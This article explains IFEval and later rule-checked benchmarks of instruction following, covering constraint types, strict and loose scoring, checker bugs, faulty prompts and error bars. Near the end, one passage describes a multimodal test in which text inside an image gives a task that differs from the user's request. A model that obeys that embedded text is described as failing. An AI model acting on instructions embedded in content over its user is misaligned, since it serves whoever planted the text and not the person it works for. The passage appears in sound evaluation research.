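# IFEval and other rule-checked tests of instruction following

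## Exact match, judges and rule checks as ways to score an answer

IFEval (Instruction-Following Eval) is a benchmark that tests whether a large language model obeys explicit requirements on the form or wording of its answer, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, which came mostly out of Google. Each of its 541 prompts combines a request, which is the task itself, with one or more constraints, which are requirements that a program can check. A short program called a checker returns pass or fail for one constraint on one answer. IFEval has 25 constraint types, which are templates with blanks to fill, such as "at least N words".

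Other researchers have since built harder tests with the same design, and developers now also use the checkers to train models. The method's appeal is easiest to see in comparison with the two alternatives, exact match and grading by another language model.

### A blog post on sleep, scored three ways

One IFEval prompt asks for a blog post about the best way to get a good night's sleep and adds the constraint "at least 400 words". Suppose first that the constraint is missing.

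Exact match compares an answer with a stored reference answer and marks it right only if the two agree. This works for closed-ended questions, such as the multiple-choice items of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or the school arithmetic of GSM8K, where the final number is either correct or not. It doesn't work for the sleep post. One good post might open with caffeine and another with bedroom temperature, and they might not share a sentence. Exact match would mark both wrong unless one happened to be the reference. Storing more references helps little, because it is hard to collect a set diverse enough to cover the valid answers, as *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) points out. Softer measures that give credit for similarity to a reference have the same problem.

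An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares other models' answers without needing a reference answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method. Its prompt for grading a single answer instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and finish with a rating from 1 to 10. For the sleep post, the output might credit the advice on regular bedtimes, fault a false statement about melatonin and end with a 7. In the pairwise version, the judge picks the better of two posts or declares a tie. Comparing many models this way takes many judgments, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single grades avoid that growth, but they can miss small differences and may shift when the judge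 model changes.

With the length constraint restored, a checker splits the post into words, counts them and compares the count with 400, so a post of 412 words passes and one of 399 fails. The checker needs no reference post or judge, but it checks only the count, so 412 words on an unrelated topic such as gardening would also pass. Another IFEval prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with instructions to include the name, location and year and to use fewer than 487 words. The checker tests only the word limit, so a short answer with the wrong builder and year would still pass.

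A few months before IFEval appeared, Zheng and colleagues wrote that a rule-based program for assessing open-ended answers would be extremely challenging to devise. IFEval avoids this problem by adding something easy to check and scoring only that. MT-Bench, the set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues built for their judges, also contains a constraint of this kind. After a travel post about Hawaii, the second turn asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A program could check that fairly easily, but in MT-Bench the judge weighs it along with the rest of the answer.

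| | Exact match | LLM judge | Rule check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | A reference answer | A judge model, a judging prompt and, for comparisons, a second answer | A constraint that a program can check |
| Cost of scoring one answer | Close to nothing | At least one call to a model | Close to nothing |
| Same answer scored twice | Same verdict | Usually the same verdict | Same verdict |
| Part of the answer examined | The final answer | The whole text, with weights that the prompt only partly fixes | The property that the constraint names |
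| The sleep post | No usable score | For example, 7 out of 10 | Pass at 412 words |

### Cost and repeatability

Judging costs more than rule checking, but the difference is easy to overstate. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) blames the high unit cost of judging for the small size of judged benchmarks, such as the popular Arena-Hard, which has 500 questions. IFEval has only 541 prompts even though scoring it is practically free, so cost can't be the whole explanation. Judging has also become cheap. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists 21 judge models priced between $0.15 and $5.00 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) as of April 2026. If one judgment takes about 1,000 tokens, a rough guess that covers the answer and the judging prompt, grading one answer to every IFEval prompt would cost between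 8 cents and $2.70.

The price of a judge matters more in training, which requires scoring far more answers than testing does. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models on constraints with 16 sampled answers per prompt and, for most experiments, 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. One pass over 60,000 prompts would require 960,000 judgments, which would cost roughly $140 to $4,800 at the same prices. A rule checker can score those answers at almost no cost, using simple operations such as counting words.

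The methods differ more clearly in repeatability. A checker is deterministic, so the same text always gets the same verdict on any machine that runs the same code. A judge can change its verdict between runs. Much of this variation, but not all, comes from the judge's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of each word is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that setting the temperature to zero cut the rate of flipped verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Small numerical variations in how the provider's servers process a query probably cause the remaining flips. Providers also replace their models, and Zheng and colleagues warn that later versions of GPT-4 may not reproduce their sample judgments.

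Repeatable scoring does not make the tested model's answers repeatable. A second request for the sleep post may produce one with 380 words. A repeatable verdict can also be wrong. Norman and colleagues found two judges that almost always repeated their own verdicts but clearly favoured answers based on their position. A checker with a bug in its word count would repeat its errors even more consistently.

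### The case for a middle ground

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues argued for rule checks mainly from the faults of the alternatives. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, and another team may not be able to reproduce the results because they depend on the particular annotators. Grading by a model depends on the evaluator being right, which nobody can guarantee, and an evaluator with serious limitations gives misleading scores. The vagueness of some instructions underlies both objections. Two careful readers can disagree about whether an answer follows the instruction "write with a funny tone", for example, without either being mistaken.

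The argument about weak evaluators holds up least well today. It was contestable even then, because Zheng and colleagues had already reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Judges have improved since. The argument about ambiguity still holds, but IFEval deals with ambiguous instructions by not scoring them. For example, one prompt asks for a funny haiku about moms that contains the words "mom" and "mother". The checker looks for the two words but doesn't score whether the haiku is funny.

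Recent papers still describe the methods in much the same terms. *CCR-Bench* (2026) credits rule-based evaluation with standardization, scalability and freedom from human or model bias, and *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) calls programmatic checks scalable and reproducible. The claim about bias is a little generous, because someone still has to choose the constraints. Zhou and colleagues chose theirs for two quite different reasons, either because they thought them easy to verify or because they thought them common in real use.

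Rule checks are supposed to keep the objectivity of exact match while allowing open-ended answers. Evidence could contradict either of these two claims.

- Objectivity: any two competent implementations of a constraint should return the same verdict on the same answer, and the verdict should match what a careful reader of the constraint would say. Frequent checker errors, or disagreement between implementations, would count against this.
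- Openness: answers that differ widely in content should all be able to pass, and passing should not force a model to give up on the request. If models could pass only with stunted or evasive text, the answer would be open-ended in name only.

Zhou and colleagues qualify the first claim by conceding that a program can fully verify very few instructions and that edge cases always remain. Neither claim implies that a high pass rate means good answers, since a 412-word post about sleep can pass a length check and still give bad advice.

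A rule check differs from exact match even when a prompt allows only a few fixed replies. Another IFEval prompt asks whether Pikachu is one of the Avengers and permits the replies "yes", "no" and "maybe". Exact match would accept only "no", but the rule check tests only whether the response uses a permitted reply, so "yes" also passes. People often group the two methods together. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) labels the IFEval metric "em", for exact match, as it does for MMLU and GSM8K.

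### Training stages, AlpacaEval and overfitting

The report on Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents the usual stages of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to produce text like the example answers it is given. One example might be the sleep prompt with a good 450-word post. The next stage trains the model on preferences, where each example is a prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on these pairs, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model.

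The alternative to DPO is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that gets a higher reward. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on preference pairs to give the preferred answer the higher score. A penalty limits how far the model moves from the starting model. Lambert and colleagues added a last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with a program. For example, the model writes several sleep posts, a checker counts the words, and only posts with at least 400 words get the reward. IF-RLVR is RLVR in which constraint checkers provide the reward.

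Researchers often use AlpacaEval to check whether such training damages response quality, or how well an answer serves the request. It has 805 instructions that represent what users typed into an early public chatbot. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 version, answer each instruction. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model scores 50% against itself.

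The judge's preference for long answers distorted that number. The baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms: which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the same two prompts scored 41.9% and 51.6%. AlpacaEval now tries to remove the influence of length, whereas several IFEval constraints test only length.

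Training can also make a benchmark score misleading, in two ways that are easy to confuse. Contamination means that the training data contains test items or close copies of them. Lambert and colleagues looked for it by searching for shared runs of eight tokens, and flagged a test prompt if the runs it shared with a single training prompt covered more than half of it. Overfitting to a benchmark means that the score has risen by more than the skill it is supposed to measure, because training suited the particular kinds of item in the test. This can happen even if no test item has leaked. For example, a training prompt that asks for an explanation of the tides in at least 600 words shares no eight-token run with the sleep prompt, so the search would miss it, but it trains the model on the same type of constraint.

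*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows how much training on tasks similar to a benchmark's can affect scores, even when no test questions leak. The study compared 56 base models, which are models before post-training. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The gap nearly disappeared once every model had received the same additional training on similar tasks. The paper treats training on the test task as something that makes scores hard to compare, not as misconduct.

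Models may have learned IFEval's 25 constraint types rather than the general skill of following constraints, and Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted in this way. Removing leaked prompts from the training data cannot show which they have learned. Testing this requires held-out constraint types, which the developers kept out of the training data altogether.

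## How IFEval builds its prompts and scores the answers

### The 25 constraint types

IFEval's 25 constraint types fall into nine groups. The table gives an example from each group and how often that group's constraints occur in the 541 prompts. The counts come from *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the benchmark to three other languages and tallies the original for comparison.

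| Group | Types | Example | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use the word "sleep" at least three times | 163 |
| Language | 1 | Write the entire answer in Hindi | 31 |
| Length constraints | 4 | Answer with at least 400 words | 143 |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript that starts with "P.S." | 53 |
| Detectable format | 6 | Give the answer a title in double angle brackets | 157 |
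| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request word for word, then answer it | 65 |
| Change cases | 3 | Use lowercase letters only | 89 |
| Start with / end with | 2 | Put the whole answer in double quotation marks | 67 |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas | 66 |

That makes 834 constraints, or about 1.5 per prompt. Of the prompts, 305 have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three. Some types affect the score much more than others. The ban on commas appears in 66 prompts, so a model that always used commas would miss at least 7.9% of all constraints. The type that offers a fixed set of replies, as in the Pikachu prompt, appears in only 10 prompts and makes up 1.2% of all constraints.

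Several constraint types require the model to include a mark that a program can find. The title constraint requires double angle brackets because a program can't easily tell whether the first line of an essay is a title. A sensible title in bold type instead would fail. One constraint type requires a divider of three asterisks between paragraphs, which produces a horizontal line in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text. Another requires two line breaks between paragraphs and a given word at the start of a certain paragraph.

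The instruction types also differ in difficulty. Dussolle and colleagues averaged strict scores over eight models and, for most types, four languages. The models correctly added a postscript 97.8% of the time, but answered entirely in JSON only 67.5% of the time and started a specified paragraph with a specified word only 67.6% of the time.

### Four steps to 541 prompts

Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with making a test prompt by simply adding constraints from the list to a request such as "write an essay." Randomly chosen constraints can conflict, for example when one asks for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. And if a constraint is always worded the same way, a good score may show only that the model can follow that wording.

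Their procedure begins with the obvious method and then repairs the results:

1. They generated a set of requests and appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each.
2. They used few-shot prompting, which shows a language model a few worked examples before the real case, to find illogical prompts, and removed those.
3. They used few-shot prompting again to rephrase the remaining prompts.
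4. They checked and edited the rephrased prompts by hand, one at a time.

The numbers and keywords in the blanks also vary, so one prompt may ask for 450 to 500 words and another for 350 to 400.

Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, the benchmark's page in a UK government collection of ready-to-run tests, shows a typical prompt. It asks for a "300+ word summary" of the Wikipedia article on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, without commas and with at least three highlighted sections. The length constraint is part of the request itself, while the other two follow in a separate sentence.

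The model receives only this text. The test file also stores the names of the three constraint types and their values, such as 300 for the word count, and the checkers use those. Rephrasing can therefore make the prompt differ from what the checker tests. If "at least 300 words" became "about 300 words", the checker would still fail an answer of 295 words. Editing by hand is supposed to catch such mismatches, but some faulty test cases got through.

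Newer benchmarks have automated part of this work. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) spread constraints over a conversation and had a language model reword them to fit. A program then discarded every task in which the rewording had changed or dropped a number or a quoted phrase. They also kept a task only if a strong model met all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts. IFEval's four steps include no such test of whether a prompt can be solved.

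### Strict and loose accuracy

Strict accuracy applies the checker, which returns true or false for a given answer and constraint, to the answer exactly as the model wrote it. The scoring code from Google Research (2024) also fails every blank answer. Otherwise, a model could satisfy the bans on commas and forbidden words, and every maximum length, by writing nothing.

Strict scoring sometimes fails an answer for a trivial reason. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model may write the right sentence but put it in bold, which Markdown marks with double asterisks on either side. A plain comparison of the characters then finds no match, although most readers would say the model followed the instruction.

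Loose accuracy tries to forgive such cases with three clean-up operations:

- delete the asterisks that Markdown uses for bold and italics
- delete the first line, in case it is an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:"
- delete the last line, in case it is a closing remark such as "Hope it helps."

Each operation is either applied or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the answer. The constraint counts as met if at least one version passes. In the cake example, the version without asterisks passes. Loose accuracy can never be lower than strict accuracy, because the unchanged original is one of the eight versions.

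### One answer and two checkers

Suppose a prompt asks for a tip for sleeping better and requires the answer to have at most 20 words and include the word "tip". The pseudocode below simplifies the two checkers and the code that calls them.

```
answer = "Sure, here is a tip:
          Keep the bedroom cool and dark and go to bed
          at the same time every night."
          (two lines: the second starts at "Keep")

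at_most_20_words(text):
    return number_of_words(text) <= 20

contains_tip(text):
    return "tip" is one of the words in text

strict(answer, checker):
    return answer is not blank and checker(answer)

loose(answer, checker):
    for each version in eight_versions(answer):
        if version is not blank and checker(version):
            return true
    return false
```

The answer contains no asterisks, so only four of its eight versions differ from one another.

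| Version | Words | At most 20 words | Contains "tip" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 21 | Fail | Pass |
| Without the first line | 16 | Pass | Fail |
| Without the last line | 5 | Pass | Pass |
| Without either line | 0 | Fail (blank) | Fail (blank) |

Under strict scoring, the answer passes the keyword check but exceeds the word limit by one word. Under loose scoring it passes both checks, which is too generous on any reading of the prompt. The answer is too long if the introduction counts as part of it, and lacks the word "tip" if the introduction doesn't count. The only version that meets both constraints is the introduction alone, which contains no advice.

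Zhou and colleagues warn of this kind of error with word counts, and the error can be much larger than one word. The scoring code splits the answer at line breaks, so a "line" may be a whole paragraph. If the limit is 100 words and a model writes two paragraphs of 90 words each, strict scoring counts 180 words and fails the answer, while loose scoring deletes one paragraph, counts 90 and passes it. Loose scoring also passes an answer if a forbidden word or comma appears only in the first paragraph. Minimum lengths don't have this problem, since deleting text can't help an answer reach 400 words.

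The code also runs the loose test for each constraint separately, so two constraints can pass on different versions of the answer even if no single version satisfies both. A comment in the code fairly describes the loose test as giving "an upper bound". Zhou and colleagues present loose accuracy as a complement to strict accuracy.

### The four scores

IFEval reports accuracy at two levels. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints in the test that the model met. Each level has a strict and a loose form, which makes four scores. Under strict scoring, the sleep tip meets one of its two constraints, so it counts as one out of two at the instruction level and as a failure at the prompt level. Under loose scoring, it gets full credit at both levels.

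Prompt-level accuracy falls quickly as prompts include more constraints. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, its instruction-level accuracy is 90%, but its prompt-level accuracy on prompts with three constraints is only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or 72.9%.

This result assumes that the model's failures on the three constraints are independent. If it always missed either all three constraints or none, prompt-level accuracy would be 90%. If it never missed more than one constraint in the same answer, the three 10% failure rates would add up to 30%, and prompt-level accuracy would be 70%.

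Most IFEval prompts have only one constraint, which softens the effect. If a model meets every constraint with the same probability *p*, independently, its expected prompt-level accuracy on the actual mix of prompts is

(305*p* + 179*p*² + 57*p*³) / 541.

For *p* = 0.9 this comes to 85.2%.

Xu and colleagues tested how 14 models handle combinations of harder constraints from the later benchmark IFBench. On average the models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, so each added constraint cut the pass rate by a little under two fifths. The pass rate for individual constraints stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in meeting constraints jointly, because the individual constraints don't get harder.

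The decline is still less steep than it would be if success on each constraint were independent. Even at 40.1% per constraint, independent successes would give about 16% for two constraints and 6% for three. One likely reason is that the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy tasks with hard ones, so successes cluster. The filter for solvable tasks may also have removed some of the worst combinations.

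### The first results

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S, the small version of a Google model, and obtained these scores:

| | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level strict | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| Instruction-level strict | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| Prompt-level loose | 79.30% | 46.95% |
| Instruction-level loose | 85.37% | 59.11% |

The IFEval paper cautions against comparing GPT-4 with PaLM 2 S because the models differ greatly in size. The table is more useful for showing how the four scores relate. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 passed 416 prompts and PaLM 2 S passed 233. Loose scoring added 13 and 21, so switching from strict to loose changed the results less than switching from prompt-level to instruction-level scoring.

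The gap between the instruction-level and prompt-level scores is also close to what we would expect if models missed each instruction independently. From GPT-4's instruction-level strict accuracy of 83.57%, the formula predicts a prompt-level score of 76.4%, and the actual score was 76.89%. For PaLM 2 S, it predicts 43.5%, and the actual score was 43.07%. This doesn't prove independence, because the formula doesn't account for differences between constraint types and the errors may cancel out. But for these two models, the prompt-level score added little information beyond the instruction-level score.

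An "IFEval score" without a label is ambiguous, because GPT-4's four scores range from 76.9% to 85.4%. Inspect Evals adds a fifth, "final accuracy", which averages the four and would be 81.3% for GPT-4. The 2023 numbers are now mainly of historical interest. According to Xu and colleagues, frontier models score near the ceiling on IFEval, but the best of the 14 models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of tasks on the rule-checked part of ComplexIF.

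### Other languages, several turns and images

The easiest way to adapt IFEval to another language is to translate the prompts and keep the checkers. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), a report on training a Finnish model, describes doing this with the translation service DeepL. The developers dropped the 31 prompts that require a response in a particular language, because their model handled only English and Finnish, and kept the other 510.

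Translating IFEval works less well for languages with a different writing system. Japanese has no capital letters and puts no spaces between words, so Dussolle and colleagues removed the three letter-case constraints from the Japanese part of M-IFEval and replaced the word count with a character limit. Native speakers also wrote new constraints and checkers for features that English lacks, such as accents in French, the letter ñ in Spanish and the different scripts of Japanese.

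These additions were the hardest part of the test. The ten constraint types with the lowest scores were all specific to one language. When told to avoid katakana, the Japanese script used for most loanwords, the eight models, which included GPT-4o and o1, did so in 14.3% of cases. They never produced the required number of ñs, though this result rests on only four prompts. A translated IFEval would not have revealed it.

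*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends IFEval prompts to 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages. It keeps the word count but changes what counts as a word. For Chinese, the checker counts each character as a word, so a limit of 100 "words" allows a much shorter text in Chinese than in English. This makes scores for length constraints hard to compare between languages. The checker also counts punctuation marks and emojis, and it splits sentences at the Chinese full stop or, in Hindi, at the vertical bar that ends a sentence. *MaXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 languages and combines rule checks with grading by a model.

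In Multi-IF's three-turn conversations, a constraint stays in force after the turn that introduced it, so the third answer must satisfy the constraints from all three turns. The average of the four scores fell for every model as the conversation went on, and for o1-preview it dropped from 87.7% at the first turn to 70.7% at the third. Part of the drop is due to the scoring, since two of the four scores require an answer to meet every constraint so far, which gets harder as constraints accumulate. Models also broke constraints they had obeyed one turn earlier.

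A model that writes a new answer at each turn can make new mistakes each time, so the failures that Multi-IF attributes to forgetting may have another cause. Xu and colleagues found no sign of forgetting in conversations of four to ten turns, where models met constraints from the first turn as often as those from the last. Unlike Multi-IF, their test fixes the earlier answers in advance and scores only the final one.

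*MM-IFEngine* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MM-IFEval, a set of 400 questions about images with 32 types of constraint. Programs check some of the constraints, and a judge model assesses the rest. For a constraint such as a sad tone, the judge compares the answer with one that the same model wrote without the constraint. Many of the constraints checked by programs concern only the text, not the image. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) gives an example from MM-IFEval in which a model satisfied the constraint without receiving the image.

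Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) returned to checking everything by program in *MM-IFEval-Pro*. Their benchmark has 1,279 test items in Chinese and English and 52 constraint subtypes. Each subtype is labelled with the languages it suits, so no Chinese prompt requires capital letters. Length checkers come in pairs, one counting English words and the other Chinese characters.

Two of the new checkers do depend on the image. One handles questions about where an object is, and measures how much the box that the model gives overlaps with the correct one. The other tests whether text in the image distracts the model from the user's request. The image shows a written task, such as classifying a restaurant review as positive or negative, while the user asks only for a transcription of the text. A model that answers "Negative" has followed the instruction in the image instead of the user's. The checker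 computes the edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's output into the text in the image, and scales it to between 0 and 1. The output passes if the result is below 0.1, which allows for small reading errors.

This last checker compares the output with a stored text, so it is closer to exact match than to IFEval's open-ended checks. Xiao and colleagues also calculate the overall score differently from IFEval, by computing the share of constraints met for each item and averaging those shares. If a model meets the only constraint on one item and one of three constraints on another, the average is 66.7%, whereas IFEval's prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy would both be 50%.

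## Errors in the checkers and the precision of the scores

### Faulty prompts in IFEval

Some faulty prompts remained in IFEval after hand editing. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) corrected those that they and other users had found, then used IFEval's prompts to build IFEval++, a larger test with nine close variants of each prompt.

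Dong and colleagues sort the faults into four classes: faulty checker code, stored settings that contradict the prompt, typos, and combinations of constraints that no answer can meet. In one case of faulty code, the prompt asks for a tweet with at least four hashtags, so the checker has to count the character "#", but it could count only the letters a to z. They changed the code to accept any character. The table groups the prompts they reworded.

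| Problem | Example | Prompts revised |
|---|---|---|
| The checker requires English, but the prompt doesn't mention it | A critique in capital letters only | 29 |
| The checker requires two different answers, but the prompt asks only for two | Two jokes about rockets | 4 |
| The checker requires an exact number, but the prompt says "at least" | A rap in at least five sections | 1 |
| The prompt bans other languages but also requires English words | A joke in Swahili only, with the words "thursday" and "amalgamation" | 3 |
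| The stored setting contradicts the prompt | The letter "o" at least six times, where the checker tests for fewer than six | 5 |
| Typo | "Exactly 6" asterisks, followed by a row of seven | 1 |
| No answer can meet all the constraints | Repeat a request that contains a comma, and use no commas | 6 |

That makes 49 of the 541 prompts, or 9.1%, not counting the code change for "#". This count overstates the problem, because the 29 prompts that failed to mention English are harmless for any model that answers an English prompt in English, and few models would tell the same joke twice.

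The five contradictory prompts and the six impossible ones are more serious. One prompt asks for the letter "o" eight times, but a model that complies fails, and one that ignores the instruction can pass. If all 11 prompts fail models that comply, a perfectly obedient model would score 98.0% under strict scoring. A two-point loss hardly mattered when GPT-4 scored 77%, but GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the revised prompts. That is about 22 failures, and 11 undeserved failures would increase the total by half.

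Loose scoring can give an answer credit for meeting constraints that contradict each other. One of the six impossible prompts asks for a story about two people who swap fingerprints, bans commas, and requires the model to repeat the request first, comma included. If the model puts the repeated request on the first line and uses no commas afterwards, the full answer passes the repetition check, and the version without its first line passes the comma check. Loose scoring tests each constraint separately, so the answer gets credit for both.

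Apart from the "#" case, Dong and colleagues corrected the prompts rather than the code. The prompt about the letter "o" now requires fewer than six, and the rap must have exactly five sections. This was the smaller change and keeps old and new scores roughly comparable, but the revised prompts require whatever the code already tested.

### Wrong code, literal code and ambiguous instructions

A wrong verdict can have three different causes, and only one of them is a bug.

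Sometimes a checker is wrong because the program doesn't do what its developer intended. The "#" checker is one example, and another is a checker with "fewer than" stored where the prompt says "at least". Anyone who compares the program with the prompt can see the mistake, and correcting it fully resolves the problem.

In other cases the program works as designed but is too literal. For example, the strict check fails a correct postscript because it is in bold. The developer has to decide how much variation to allow, and allowing more causes its own problems, as it did with the loose word counts.

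Ambiguous instructions are harder to deal with. They can only be fixed by rewriting the prompt, because no program can match every reader's interpretation. For example, "Use Swahili language only" may or may not allow the two English words that the same prompt requires, and a word limit may or may not include an introductory line.

Bugs are weak evidence against the claim that rule checks are objective, since two careful programmers would agree on how to fix them. Literal checks are a bigger problem for the claim, because competent programmers could make different decisions about bold type or capital letters in headings, and their checkers would then score the same answer differently.

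### What audits of checkers have found

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, give an idea of how often such decisions matter. Their benchmark combines up to 20 constraints in one prompt, from a pool of 22 that programs can check. After a pilot audit, they chose to be strict about intent and lenient about markup. For example, headings may use any capitalization, any list marker counts as a bullet, and the JSON checker ignores the code fence (the marks that set off a block of code) around the JSON. The audit flipped 8.0% of the verdicts, so a team that had kept its first reasonable draft of the checkers would have published noticeably different scores.

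They then compared 19 of the finished checkers with about 500 labels they had assigned by hand without seeing the checkers' results. Eighteen checkers matched the labels every time. The other one, which tests whether an answer names at least two sources, wrongly failed three of 15 answers. This constraint also depends the most on meaning, because a program has to recognize what counts as a source.

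The audit also found a bug in the checker for titles of at most ten words, which reads the first line of the answer and had accepted an opening code fence as a short title. Anand and Chattaraj fixed the bug and rescored the stored answers, so the perfect agreement applies to the checkers after the fix. The samples were also small, with 15 to 31 labels per checker. A checker that makes no mistakes on 15 answers could still have an error rate of up to 18%, at the 95% confidence level. The result is encouraging for the 18 checkers as a group, but there are too few labels to establish that any particular checker is reliable.

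Some combinations of constraints are also impossible to satisfy, even when there is agreement on each constraint alone. Of the 231 possible pairs in this benchmark, 15 are incompatible, such as a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Anand and Chattaraj chose their combinations at random and deliberately kept the impossible ones, because real prompts contain them too. Some of the failures in their results are therefore unavoidable.

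*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Its most striking figures come mainly from mathematics, where a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. These checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct ones. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, which had been rewritten but were all equivalent to the stored answer.

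These rates don't carry over to IFEval, because a word counter doesn't compare responses with a stored answer. The review's conclusion about the direction of errors is more useful. Gupta and Joshi find that programs that match answers mostly err by rejecting good responses, while programs that test a proxy for the real goal tend to accept bad ones. Most constraint checkers are accurate about the constraint itself, but as tests of whether a response is good, they would belong in the second group.

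Audits of benchmarks for agents, which carry out longer tasks with tools, also found some checkers too strict and others too lenient. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 checker defects in a benchmark for reviving old software, 24 of which rejected good work. In all but one case, the developers had at first blamed the model. *Veritas* (2026) examined official checkers from other agent benchmarks and found that they were more often too lenient than too strict.

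### When checker errors change a ranking

Gupta and Joshi use a simple formula for the effect of wrong verdicts on rewards, and it works for benchmark scores too. Let *t* be the share of answers that really meet the constraint, *f* the share of bad answers that the checker passes, and *m* the share of good answers that it fails. The measured score is then

*f* + (1 − *f* − *m*)*t*.

With *f* = 1% and *m* = 3%, a model whose true score is 90% gets 87.4%, and one at 80% gets 77.8%. Both scores are too low, but the models are still ranked correctly, and the gap between them shrinks only from 10 points to 9.6.

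This result depends on the checker making mistakes at the same rates for both models. Anand and Chattaraj make a similar assumption when they write that the remaining bias cancels out in comparisons, but it may not. The title bug helped only answers that began with a code fence, and some models use code fences much more than others. Averaging over repeated runs doesn't remove such an error.

### Sampling error

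Even with perfect checkers, 541 prompts are only a sample of those that someone could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For a pass-or-fail score *p* on *n* prompts it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 scored 82.4% on IFEval's 541 prompts, so the standard error is √(0.824 × 0.176 / 541) = 0.016, or 1.6 points. The newer benchmark IFBench has 300 prompts, and a score of 45% there has a standard error of 2.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

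| | 82.4% on 541 prompts | 45% on 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.6 points | 2.9 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 79.2% to 85.6% | 39.4% to 50.6% |
| Difference needed between two models, if each score stands alone | about 4.5 points | about 8.0 points |
| Difference needed in a typical paired comparison | about 3.2 points | about 5.6 points |

The formula treats the prompts as independent, so it suits prompt-level scores. Using it for instruction-level accuracy, with *n* = 834, is riskier because constraints in the same prompt share one answer. If a model tends to pass or fail them together, the 834 constraints provide less information than 834 separate tests. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for the grouping. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was about three times the simple one. The correction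 for IFEval is probably much smaller, since most of its prompts have only one constraint.

A standard error of 1.6 points also covers only the variation expected across new prompts of the same kinds. IFEval has 25 constraint types, and the formula doesn't measure how the model would do on others.

Some of the variation comes from the model, not from the choice of prompts. Dong and colleagues sampled ten answers to each IFEval prompt. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had scored 73.0% with one answer per prompt, but it passed all ten times on only 53.0% of the prompts. So it passed only some of the time on at least a fifth of the prompts. For Llama 3.3 70B, the two figures were 92.1% and 85.6%.

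Many teams avoid this variation by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This makes the score easier to reproduce but not necessarily more precise. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation. At a lower temperature, a model that passed a prompt 60% of the time might always pass it, which can increase the differences between prompts. He suggests averaging the scores of several answers to each prompt instead.

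### Why paired comparisons are tighter

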